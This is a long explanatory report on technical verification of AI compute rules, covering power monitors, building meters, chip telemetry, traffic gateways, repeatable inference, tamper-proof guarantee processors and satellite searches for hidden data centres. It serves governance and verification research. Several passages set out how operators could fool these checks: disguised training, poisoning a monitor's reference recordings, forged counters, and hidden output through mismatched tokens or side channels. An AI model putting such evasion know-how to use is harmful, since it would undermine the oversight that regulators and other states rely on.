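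The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but this is weak evidence of a low alarm rate because the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The chip generated answers for only about 29 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during that period, but so short a test cannot rule out a rate of up to about six an hour while the chip is generating answers. None of the day's recordings included prompt processing.

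Kimpson also fitted a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's design to recordings from the same chip, which allows a direct comparison:

| | Classifier | Matching the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings needed | Training, disguised training and permitted work | Permitted work only |
| Hidden episodes detected | 188 of 188 | 188 of 188 |
| Alarms in 29 minutes of declared inference | 3 | 0 |
| Time in alarm during undeclared non-AI work | 0% | 99.8% |
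| Meaning of an alarm | The work looks like training | The work does not match the declaration |

The approaches suit different rules. The alarms about undeclared non-AI work are a nuisance if a law restricts only training, but they are correct if an agreement requires the operator to declare everything its chips do. In either case, an alarm would only start an inquiry, since the operator may have made an honest mistake. An alarm also does not prove that anyone produced a new model, because the matching software flagged a run that went through all the steps of training but discarded every update.

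Classifiers can be unpredictable on kinds of work they were not fitted to. Kimpson fitted two more classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on the new data. The one fitted to ordinary work completely missed the disguised run that most resembled declared work. The one also fitted to disguised training caught that run but classified all the declared prompt processing as training. It did so even though prompt processing was the only kind of inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. A verifier could not have known beforehand which mistake to expect.

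Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has more than 2,000 times as many. A real operator might declare dozens of models and change them every month. Kimpson did not test how much recording that would take or whether such a varied reference would make it easier for training to go unnoticed. The margin was already thin, because a few windows of permitted work scored as high as the disguised run that was hardest to detect.

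### When the reference is wrong

Kimpson's reference has two sets of recordings. The software learns what permitted work looks like from one set, then uses the other to set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of that set's recordings fall below.

If the verifier leaves a permitted task out of both sets, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the operator runs that task. When the reference contained only answer generation, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

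A more dangerous failure occurs when a task is missing only from the first set. Kimpson tested this with idle time. Because the first set contained no idle recordings, the software gave very high scores to those in the second set. These scores raised the threshold so high that training no longer reached it. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so its output would have looked exactly like that of a working monitor with an honest operator.

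An operator could cause the same failure by secretly training while the verifier makes the recordings. In Kimpson's test, 90 seconds of training in a half-hour set of recordings was enough to completely hide the disguised run that was hardest to detect. The verifier therefore has to be sure what the chip is doing during the recording, which is the problem the monitor is meant to solve. That may be easier for half an hour than for a year, for example if inspectors load the software themselves and watch it run.

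Inspectors can also test the finished monitor by running some training openly. The monitor with the idle-time fault flagged only 0.17% of this training, so the test would reveal the fault. But the monitor with 90 seconds of training in its reference flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the hardest disguised run. The test runs should therefore include some that closely resemble the permitted work.

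Inspectors would need several visits to make a good reference, and another whenever the operator declared a new kind of work. When Kimpson used about four minutes of recordings from one day as the reference, the software flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

### A meter for the whole building

Putting a probe on every chip in a large data centre would take a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on the building's power supply could detect a large training run. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one using their own model of inference and Ko and Zhu's model of training. The main job made up 90% of the computing load, and smaller training jobs made up the rest. The detector had to classify the main job as training or inference.

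The detector looked for the rhythm of training iterations, between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. This rhythm drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so the detector divided each five-minute recording into short overlapping pieces and searched for a strong frequency that changed only gradually from one piece to the next. Sonar operators and astronomers use the same technique to follow faint signals. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

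The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. Ordinary electricity meters that record use every quarter of an hour or so are far too slow, but industrial meters can easily do this.

The simulated operator tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, 46 combinations in all. The detector still found at least 95% of the training in 43 of them. The most effective disguise, a variant they tested separately, hid 73% of the five-minute recordings. A training run lasts for weeks, however, so a verifier can combine the evidence from many recordings. For each one, Kimpson and colleagues calculated p, the probability that a facility with no large training run would produce a score at least that high, and converted it into a weight:

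e = 1/(2√p)

They multiplied the weights together throughout the day and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A recording with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 reduces it by about 30%. It therefore takes five recordings in a row with p = 0.01 to raise an alarm. An honest facility should have at most a 0.1% chance of triggering an alarm, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 honest days triggered one.

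Within a day, this method caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. Watching for longer would not have helped with most of the others, because the evidence against them did not build up over time. But in a small training experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another strong disguise took 267% more, and the method caught every run that used it within six hours.

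These costs would deter a company that competes on price, but a government that badly wanted a secret model might accept them. They are also uncertain, since Kimpson and colleagues measured them by training a 30-million-parameter model on one chip. Tuning the training settings for the cheaper disguise reduced its cost to 81%.

The detector finds a rhythm, which can have causes other than training. In further simulations, Kimpson and colleagues created five non-training loads with a similar rhythm, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. More elaborate classifiers mistook all five for training at least 97% of the time. A facility allowed to do small training runs would also be a problem, because a meter on the whole supply cannot easily show the size of each run.

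Honest operators may also remove the rhythm because the swings in power can disturb the electricity grid. *EasyRider* proposes equipment to smooth them. A verifier would then need to place the meter between this equipment and the chips, and would have to inspect the wiring to find that point.

The biggest weakness is that the data are simulated. Ko and Zhu's model agrees broadly with public power records, but companies keep detailed measurements of whole facilities confidential. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes the same lack of real data. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) provides power measurements of H100s during training, fine-tuning and inference, taken ten times a second. Researchers could use these to improve the simulation, but Vercellino and colleagues also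 had to use a model to scale their measurements up to a whole data centre. A convincing test would require an operator to let outsiders meter a working data centre.

Grid companies already collect power readings at substations. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for training jobs spread over several sites by checking whether the sites' power use rose and fell together. They tested the method on a simulated grid with three data centres. The method uses one reading a second, which is too slow to follow individual training iterations reliably, so it looks for shared changes lasting 10 to 30 seconds. They designed it to help keep the grid stable. A regulator could use it to help choose which sites to visit, but it would not show what those sites were computing.

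### How much hidden work power readings can miss

Many rules depend on the amount of training compute, which is harder to measure than the type of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computation a chip could do without its total energy use giving it away. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. A verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could plausibly explain. The energy available for hidden operations is therefore the gap between the highest plausible total and what the chip really used on declared work:

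hidden operations ≤ [D × (e_max − e_min) + O] / e_hidden

Here D is the number of declared operations, e_max and e_min are the most and least energy each could use, O is the uncertainty about power used for anything other than computing, and e_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. On an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule. The least energy a hidden operation used was 0.51 trillionths. The range of 1.09 trillionths for each declared operation leaves enough energy for about two hidden ones.

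The chip also needs time to do the hidden work, which lowers the limit. In the worst case, an organisation could still hide 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could perform in the declared format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a theoretical maximum. In actual runs, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising its energy use above a plausible level.

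The limit falls to 0.34 if the verifier can repeat the declared work on similar hardware and knows the speed at which the operator's chip was running. No deployable method can yet confirm that speed from outside, and repeating the work hardly helps without it. With further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the chip's idle power, the limit falls to 0.059. Kimpson and colleagues calculated this for only one chip, but the same share of a 20,000-chip cluster would still equal about 1,200 chips. Power readings are therefore better evidence that a large training run is under way than of how much compute it has used.

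### Tenants and owners

A cloud provider can collect telemetry without relying on its customer, who controls the program but usually not the underlying machine. The provider could combine these readings with the billed chip-hours to estimate how much time the customer spent on training. But Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does not distinguish between types of training, so it could not confirm that a customer was training a recommender system, which the November 2026 export rule exempts, rather than a language model.

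The provider also decides how suspicious a reading must be before acting on it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a workload is training. They expect providers to set a high threshold to avoid accusing legitimate customers, while a regulator would want a low one. A regulator that relies on a provider's monitoring should therefore set the threshold itself or ask for the probabilities. It should also check that the provider monitors its own AI laboratory in the same way.

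When the operator owns the chips, the regulator cannot assume that the telemetry is accurate. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that someone with full control of the machine can reset, forge or suppress its counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their method would need in this case: a tamper-resistant way of reading the counters, signatures that prevent an operator from replaying old readings, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Chips do not yet offer all of these in a form that a regulator could rely on.

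Monfared and colleagues suggest tests that a verifier can run on an untrusted machine. In one, the verifier sends the chip a calculation with random inputs and times the answer, which tends to take longer if the chip is busy with other work. Another checks whether data is in the chip's own memory, which hidden work might also need. A verifier can use these tests to look for signs that a chip is busier than its owner admits, but not to tell what the chip is doing. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators, not proof.

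Outside probes and meters avoid the problem of forged telemetry, but the regulator has to get into the building, install them and stop the operator from interfering with them. The regulator may not need a probe on every chip. If a hidden run uses a fifth of the chips in a cluster, probes on 14 chips chosen at random have about a 96% chance of including at least one chip in the run. This assumes the operator does not know which chips have probes. A probe clamped to a cable is easy to see, and an operator could run the hidden job on other chips. To prevent this, inspectors would have to move the probes without notice or put a sealed one on every machine.

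## Recording data-centre traffic and repeating the computation

Power readings can show that a large training run is probably under way, but not which model it produced or whether the operator declared it. For that, a verifier needs evidence of the computation itself, and several proposals describe much the same way of collecting it. The operator commits to a record of its work at the time, usually by giving the verifier a hash, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the data. Later, the verifier picks some of the records at random. The operator sends the data behind them to a facility that both sides trust, which repeats the computation and checks whether the result matches. The verifier learns whether the records were accurate without seeing the model or the customers' data.

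### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies this idea to training:

1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory and logs a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with enough detail to show how the run produced those snapshots.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their logs.
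4. The developer matches each logged hash to a declared training run.
5. The trusted facility repeats parts of that run to confirm that the transcript is genuine and the run obeyed the rules.

A snapshot that matches no declared run is evidence of undeclared training.

The number of chips to inspect depends on how much of the available chip time a forbidden run would take. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and uses 3,250 of them for 90 days, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. A random chip has a 3.25% chance of having taken part, so inspecting 91 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. The operator could instead spread the run over all 100,000 chips and finish in about three days. If each chip takes one snapshot a month at an unpredictable time, about a tenth of the chips would still record the run, and 30 inspections would be enough for the same 95% chance.

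A larger stock of chips requires more inspections, because the same run takes up a smaller share of it. If the operator had a million chips, finding one of the 3,250 would take about 920 inspections. A run a hundred times the size, like those behind today's leading models, would occupy 325,000 of the million chips for 90 days, so eight inspections would be enough to catch it.

Shavit left two problems unsolved. The first is that a developer might forge a transcript that leads to the right snapshots but hides how it really trained the model. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed how to test for data and code designed to fool such checks among the open research problems. The second is that repeating a computation often gives a slightly different result.

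### Repeating a few steps of training

Repeating a whole training run would take about as much computation as the original. The result might also be inconclusive because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two runs that start from different random parameters end with different but equally valid models. Short stretches of training are easier to check. If the developer has committed to the model's state at one point and to the data that came next, a verifier can repeat a few steps and expect almost exactly the same result.

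In April 2026, Ansari rated proof-of-training methods as still needing research and development. Five months later, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues released a language model with 1.61 billion parameters whose training anyone can check step by step (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). An auditor can repeat any single step on one ordinary computer and get the same result bit for bit, even with a different kind of processor from those in the original cluster.

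To achieve this, the developers at the company Gensyn made every machine add numbers in the same order and round them the same way. They also fixed the order of the training data so that it did not depend on how many chips were in use. No single auditor could repeat the whole run, so the developers split the work among volunteers who each certify individual steps.

This solves much of the repeatability problem for a small model whose developer wants people to check it, but Llama 3.1 405B has about 250 times as many parameters. The fixed order of operations also slows the chips. Donaghy and colleagues published all their data and code, whereas a commercial developer would disclose its own only inside a trusted facility.

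*OVIG* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It treats exact repetition as hard to achieve in training software built for speed, so it compares the changes each step makes to the model and accepts small numerical differences. Donaghy and colleagues object that approximate checks could miss a backdoor, since a developer can plant one with only a few training examples. This objection is serious if the rule is about what a model has learned, but it matters less for a compute threshold, because training on a few examples takes far fewer than 10^25 operations.

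### One message through the gateway

Shavit's scheme relies on firmware inside chips that the operator owns. Cankaya and colleagues would instead record everything that enters or leaves the data centre. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on the cables between the AI servers and the outside world. An operator gains little from a secret training run if it cannot get the results out. The verifier would hold a hash of anything the operator sends out.

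Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot:

1. The question arrives in encrypted form, and equipment at the edge of the data centre decrypts it.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of the message's address label that a sender could use to hide information, such as freely chosen port numbers.
3. It computes a hash of the question and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. An AI server writes the answer, which passes through the gateway on its way out. The gateway hashes it too and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot signal by varying the gaps between messages.
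5. The operator stores the question and answer, along with a note of which hashes cover them.
6. Months later, the verifier picks one of those hashes and challenges the operator to explain it.
7. The operator sends the stored question and answer to the trusted facility. The facility runs the model again, rebuilds the outgoing messages and hashes them.

If the new hash matches the old one, the operator's account of that answer is true. If the operator had instead sent out part of a secret model, no question and answer it declared would produce the same hash.

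A match does not show what else the chips were doing at the time. The verifier would still have to compare the declared work with the chips' total capacity, and Kimpson and colleagues showed that power readings alone leave a wide margin for hidden work. An operator could also run a secret computation whose useful result is very short, such as a yes-or-no answer. Cankaya and colleagues accept that blocking every bit of hidden output is probably impossible.

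### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

Rival governments would struggle to agree on a processor for this job, because either might suspect the other of hiding a flaw in it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable adversary. They therefore propose that each side rely on its own processors and watch the other side's output.

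The operator and the verifier both monitor the signal using optical splitters, simple components that send a copy of the light in a fibre down a second path. The operator gets a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the signal contains nothing else. It also controls the signal's timing, to stop the verifier's processor from leaking information through the gaps between hashes. The verifier has a splitter after the timing equipment, so it can check that the operator has not changed the hashes.

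The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite the address labels, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side therefore picks a number and commits to it before either reveals its choice. The gateway then combines the two numbers, so neither side can steer the result.

The operator might still worry that the verifier could guess what a hash stands for. Many chatbots send their answers one token at a time, and a model typically has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. A verifier could hash every token and look for the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. To prevent this, they suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or computing each hash over many messages.

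### Storage, cost and the building

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second all year. They assumed that each token travels in its own message of about 200 bytes and gets its own hash. The verifier would have to store about 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of hashes a year, and the operator about 1,260 petabytes of messages. At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, the operator's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

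This estimate leaves out backup copies and the servers that hold the disks, but is probably still too high. Compressing the data and putting several tokens in each message could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Physical supervision is a much bigger problem, and Cankaya and colleagues do not try to solve it. The scheme fails if data can leave the data centre by any route other than the gateway. Someone would have to make sure that no employee carries out a disk and that nobody has laid a second cable. The operator might also send signals by radio, through the power lines or by varying the building's heat. These methods are slow, but the operator controls the building and has years to use them.

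The gateway also exists only as a specification and a software simulation. Cankaya and colleagues ran the simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100,000. Other groups have built most of the parts separately. For example, researchers have run traffic-cleaning devices at full link speed, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of devices that record and time-stamp network traffic. But nobody has put the parts together and let a skilled team try to get data past them.

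### Why the same computation gives different results

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip model, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. The order can slightly change the result, and even a tiny difference can make a language model choose another word, which changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the word it rated most likely, and produced 80 different answers. An auditor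 who only compared outputs would therefore accuse honest operators. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of how to repeat GPU calculations on ordinary processors, starts from the same problem.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid much of the problem by checking the operator's answer instead of generating a new one. For each token, the verifier uses the operator's preceding text and random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) to work out what the model would have chosen. One difference therefore doesn't affect the comparisons after it, and more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Checking is also faster than generating the answer, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

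One test looked for operators secretly running a lower-precision version of a model, with parameters stored in 4 bits instead of 16. It distinguished this version from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. When the operator also supplied numerical fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough. But a fingerprint shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, and the operator might have got the text from somewhere else.

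Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the main test could reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the model's word choices when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator, but not when the verifier had to allow for two types of chip. A regulator should therefore require operators to report which chips they used.

The few tokens that do not match are a problem for the gateway because an operator could choose them to encode a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token could get through this way. At that rate, 200,000 chips working at full speed could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. By comparison, an operator that signalled by faking hardware failures could send only about a thousand bits a day.

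### Getting exactly the same answer

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness is not random at all. With widely used inference software and no special settings, NVIDIA chips gave identical results every time if five things stayed the same:

- the chip model
- the model's exact parameters
- the way the operator divided the model among chips
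- the software versions
- the number of requests the chips handled together

The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parallel calculations add their results in whatever order they finished.

Cankaya then wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip on ordinary processors. In a test on part of a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly. A verifier could therefore check an operator's work without owning the same chips. The rounding errors are also useful evidence, because an operator that lies about its hardware or software will usually report results that its declared set-up could not have produced.

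Checking only a random sample keeps the amount of repeated computation small. Cankaya's example is a daily check of 3,200 conversations, each 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. This takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation used each day to answer requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do these checks for a data centre of any size.

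These results cover only inference on NVIDIA chips. The program does not yet reproduce mixture-of-experts models, the design of most leading models, although Cankaya expects extending it to be straightforward. Training is harder to reproduce because its backward pass more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. DeepSeek uses software that keeps the order fixed, so a rule could require such software.

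A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs, would remove the need for a trusted facility, but it is still far too slow. Figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite for a 13-billion-parameter model imply that proving one 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days of calculation. A trusted facility is therefore necessary for now, and Baker and colleagues list building one as a task still to do.

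### A processor that watches each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything going in or out. This processor could monitor the chip's work as it happens, whereas the gateway records only traffic entering or leaving the data centre.

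The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts stating how many operations its chip contributed to a result. When chips passed results to one another, their guarantee processors would add up the receipts. The final receipt could confirm that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train without revealing the exact figure. If the receipts accounted for the chips' full capacity and none belonged to a forbidden run, they would also show that the chips had not carried out such a run.

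A developer might still do part of the computation on unmonitored chips and bring in the results as training data. Petrie and colleagues regard this as an open problem but expect that researchers can solve it.

Guarantee processors could report violations or prevent them. If they only report, the owner can break a rule but cannot produce receipts showing compliance. If they enforce, they block forbidden jobs or stop the chip when the owner's licence expires. Petrie and colleagues think enforcement could work against groups that do not fear punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. Mistakes would also do more harm under enforcement, since a badly written rule could halt legitimate work.

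### Tampering, control and delay

The owner would have the hardware in its own building for years, and a government could assign a whole laboratory to breaking into it. Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that detects intrusion and erases the chip's secret keys, so that the chip could no longer sign receipts. The enclosure might also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. They would publish the design so that all sides could look for flaws.

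Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in SGX, a protected area in Intel processors, and that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure. Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering, as seals do in nuclear inspections, because no hardware can prevent every attack. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, so someone would have to keep a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

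Another objection is that whoever controls the rules could shut down a rival's data centres. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest that several parties should approve any enforcement action. Ansari expects many states to find concentrating the power of remote shutdown in one place unacceptable, but points out that nobody has produced a detailed design for sharing it.

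Petrie and colleagues also reply that guarantee processors limited to reporting would give governments no coercive power they do not already have. This is a better answer, provided that nobody can add enforcement later. David Dalrymple, a co-author who had the original idea, imagined hardware that would enforce agreed rules by itself but block any update that weakened its owner's privacy, such as one requiring it to report to the authorities. The group concluded that blocking such updates was probably infeasible in early versions, partly because it is hard to define a forbidden update precisely. They think it would probably be better to limit the processors to verification and leave out any means of forcing an update on the owner. That would reassure buyers but also let an owner keep using firmware with a known security flaw.

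The hardest objection to answer may be that the hardware would take too long to develop. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If chip designers started at the end of 2026, the hardware would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and colleagues respond that early versions could use existing security features and network cards, with seals and cameras for physical protection. They concede that the full system might still arrive too late.

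A gateway needs no new AI chips, so governments could test one much sooner. Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with one AI server, one gateway and one verification server. They expect that a small team of engineers could build this setup in a few months.

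## States that might hide data centres from an agreement

Gateways and power probes can only check data centres the verifier already knows about. This is manageable under national law, because a government can search its own territory for hidden facilities with the help of tax records, grid companies and the police. But in an agreement between rival states, the government with those powers may be the one hiding the facilities.

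Suppose two rival states agree to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP and let inspectors check the reports. Reaching that total in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation, which draw about 40 megawatts before cooling. A state could pass every inspection at its known data centres and still cheat by doing an unreported run in a converted factory or spreading it over several buildings. Baker and colleagues therefore count scattered chips as one cluster if a single organisation controls them.

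### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues' six layers are separate sets of methods, each of which could in principle check both declared and undeclared computing.

| Layer | What it observes | Whom the verifier must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data each chip runs | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Some features exist, but researchers have often broken similar ones |
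| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The makers of the taps, which both sides inspect | The strongest version needs redesigned networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors, with repeated computation | Power draw, temperature and similar readings | The makers of the sensors and the operators of a trusted facility | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Employees with access to the facts | Could start soon |
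| Interviews | Contradictions in employees' answers | The interviewers' judgement | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Informants, communications and computer systems | The state that collects the intelligence | Already in use |

The technical layers need an extra element to deal with hidden clusters, such as chips that stop working without a current licence. A hidden cluster of these chips would soon become useless. But older chips have no such lock, and a secret factory could make new ones without it, so the verifier would still have to find both. Replacing the older chips would also be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

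The layers can compensate for one another's weaknesses because defeating one usually involves people who might reveal the scheme through another. For example, a state might alter a chip's design during manufacture to disable its logging. An expert with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that such a change normally goes through several approvals and becomes known to many people in the company. Any of them could talk to a verifier or an intelligence agency.

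Having several layers of detection helps more if they fail independently. If three such layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 87.5% of the time. But a state can weaken all three layers that rely on people (whistleblowing, interviews and spying) by giving the secret work to a few dozen loyal, closely watched employees.

### Which methods are ready, and how intrusive they are

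*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. It reaches this conclusion despite assuming difficult conditions, including that developers can split training across small sites with little loss of efficiency. One of its schemes would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use to analyse confidential records.

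Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods:

- **No permission needed from the suspected state:** satellite and aerial sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **Access needed:** inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- **Special hardware needed:** chips that report their location or signal forbidden use.

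They estimate that whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence need the least further research, and the two hardware methods the most. Baker and colleagues agree about whistleblowers but treat financial audits and satellite images only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them even if the verifier used them well. Harack and colleagues likewise think that methods used without a state's cooperation can reveal its broad activities, such as its investment in chips and power, but little about its computations. The methods that are ready now are therefore better at finding data centres than at establishing what computations they run.

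Wasil and colleagues expected location tracking to need new hardware, but NVIDIA already does it with existing chips. The tracking is less helpful against a state, which can disconnect its chips or have a laboratory try to extract their keys.

The studies also differ on how much a state would have to reveal. Wasil and colleagues regard thorough inspections as invasive and suggest giving inspectors only enough access to rule out a forbidden run. Harack and colleagues expect monitoring hardware to protect secrets better, since it can report whether a computation followed the rules without disclosing the computation. Baker and colleagues would have both sides scan this hardware and take apart a random sample to rule out hidden functions.

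Even whistleblowing may need the suspected state's permission. Anyone abroad can offer whistleblowers a reward, but the stronger programme that Baker and colleagues describe includes regular face-to-face meetings between employees and the verifier. The state would have to allow these meetings and not punish employees for attending.

### What satellites can see

Large AI data centres produce so much heat that most have cooling equipment outside the building. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, explains in its *Methodology* how to identify one from above. Analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which an equally large warehouse does not have.

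Satellite images can also show when a building starts operating. For Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a profile of a site in Inner Mongolia, analysts looked for the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in these images. They also used vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside as evidence.

Satellite and aerial images can contradict an operator's own account. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15.

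In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists study concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for finding unknown sites. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, and a state hiding a data centre would try to suppress all of these. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, so an intelligence agency searching one country could probably do better. But Epoch AI also says it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, and the hidden cluster in the example needs only 40.

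A state could put a data centre underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea. It could also build one inside a power station, where the electricity would not have to cross the public grid. Disguising one as an ordinary industrial building would be simpler and might also work. At Colossus 2, the larger SpaceXAI site in Memphis, 121 chillers could support about 200 megawatts, so a 40-megawatt cluster would need about 25, and many industrial buildings have cooling equipment on that scale.

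Satellite images are most likely to reveal a new facility during construction. The buildings at Horinger took about two years on average to go from unfinished shell to full operation, which gives analysts many chances to photograph them. Converting a factory that already has cooling and a large grid connection would take less time and change less on the outside.

### Estimating the number of chips at Colossus 2

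Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its chips from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the cooling visible in June 2026 at enough for about 850 megawatts of IT power, the power that the computing equipment uses. Dividing this by the power needed for each chip gives the number of chips:

chips = IT power / (server power per chip × 1.14)

The factor of 1.14 allows for networking and other equipment outside the AI servers. According to a stock-market filing by the company, its first 110,000 processors at the site used about 210 megawatts, or 1.91 kilowatts each. The estimate is therefore:

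850,000 kW / (1.91 kW × 1.14) ≈ 390,000 chips

Epoch AI finds that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that estimates of cooling capacity could be off by up to a factor of two.

| Source of the figure | Chips at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| Central estimate from cooling | 390,000 |
| Range with an error factor of 1.4 | 280,000 to 550,000 |
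| Range with an error factor of 2 | 195,000 to 780,000 |
| Company filing, all phases | At least 440,000 |

The filing's total is well within the narrower range. But the test was easier than a real search because the power per chip came from the same filing, and a state hiding a data centre would not publish such figures. Epoch AI also relied on the company's figures for its final estimate of 946 megawatts.

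Without such a filing, the verifier has to guess which chips the site uses. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger uses 170 megawatts to supply the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or about 480 H100s per megawatt. Colossus 2, with NVIDIA's newer chips, supplies the equivalent of about 1,180 H100s per megawatt. A verifier who assumed that a site used Huawei chips when it held smuggled NVIDIA ones would underestimate its compute by a factor of about 2.5, on top of the error in the power estimate.

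These estimates are still good enough for broad comparisons. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger at roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a gap much larger than the likely error. But estimates this rough cannot show whether a data centre is just above or below an agreed limit, so the verifier would need to inspect the site in close cases.

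### Counting the chips that should exist

A verifier can also look for hidden clusters without knowing where they are, by working out how many chips are missing:

missing chips = made + imported − exported − scrapped − found at declared sites

It is difficult to estimate a country's total compute from public data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the compute available to China. Adding up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds gives the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s. Estimating how much China's AI companies need gives about 2.8 million. The figures are close, but the first includes chips outside China, and the second involves a lot of guesswork.

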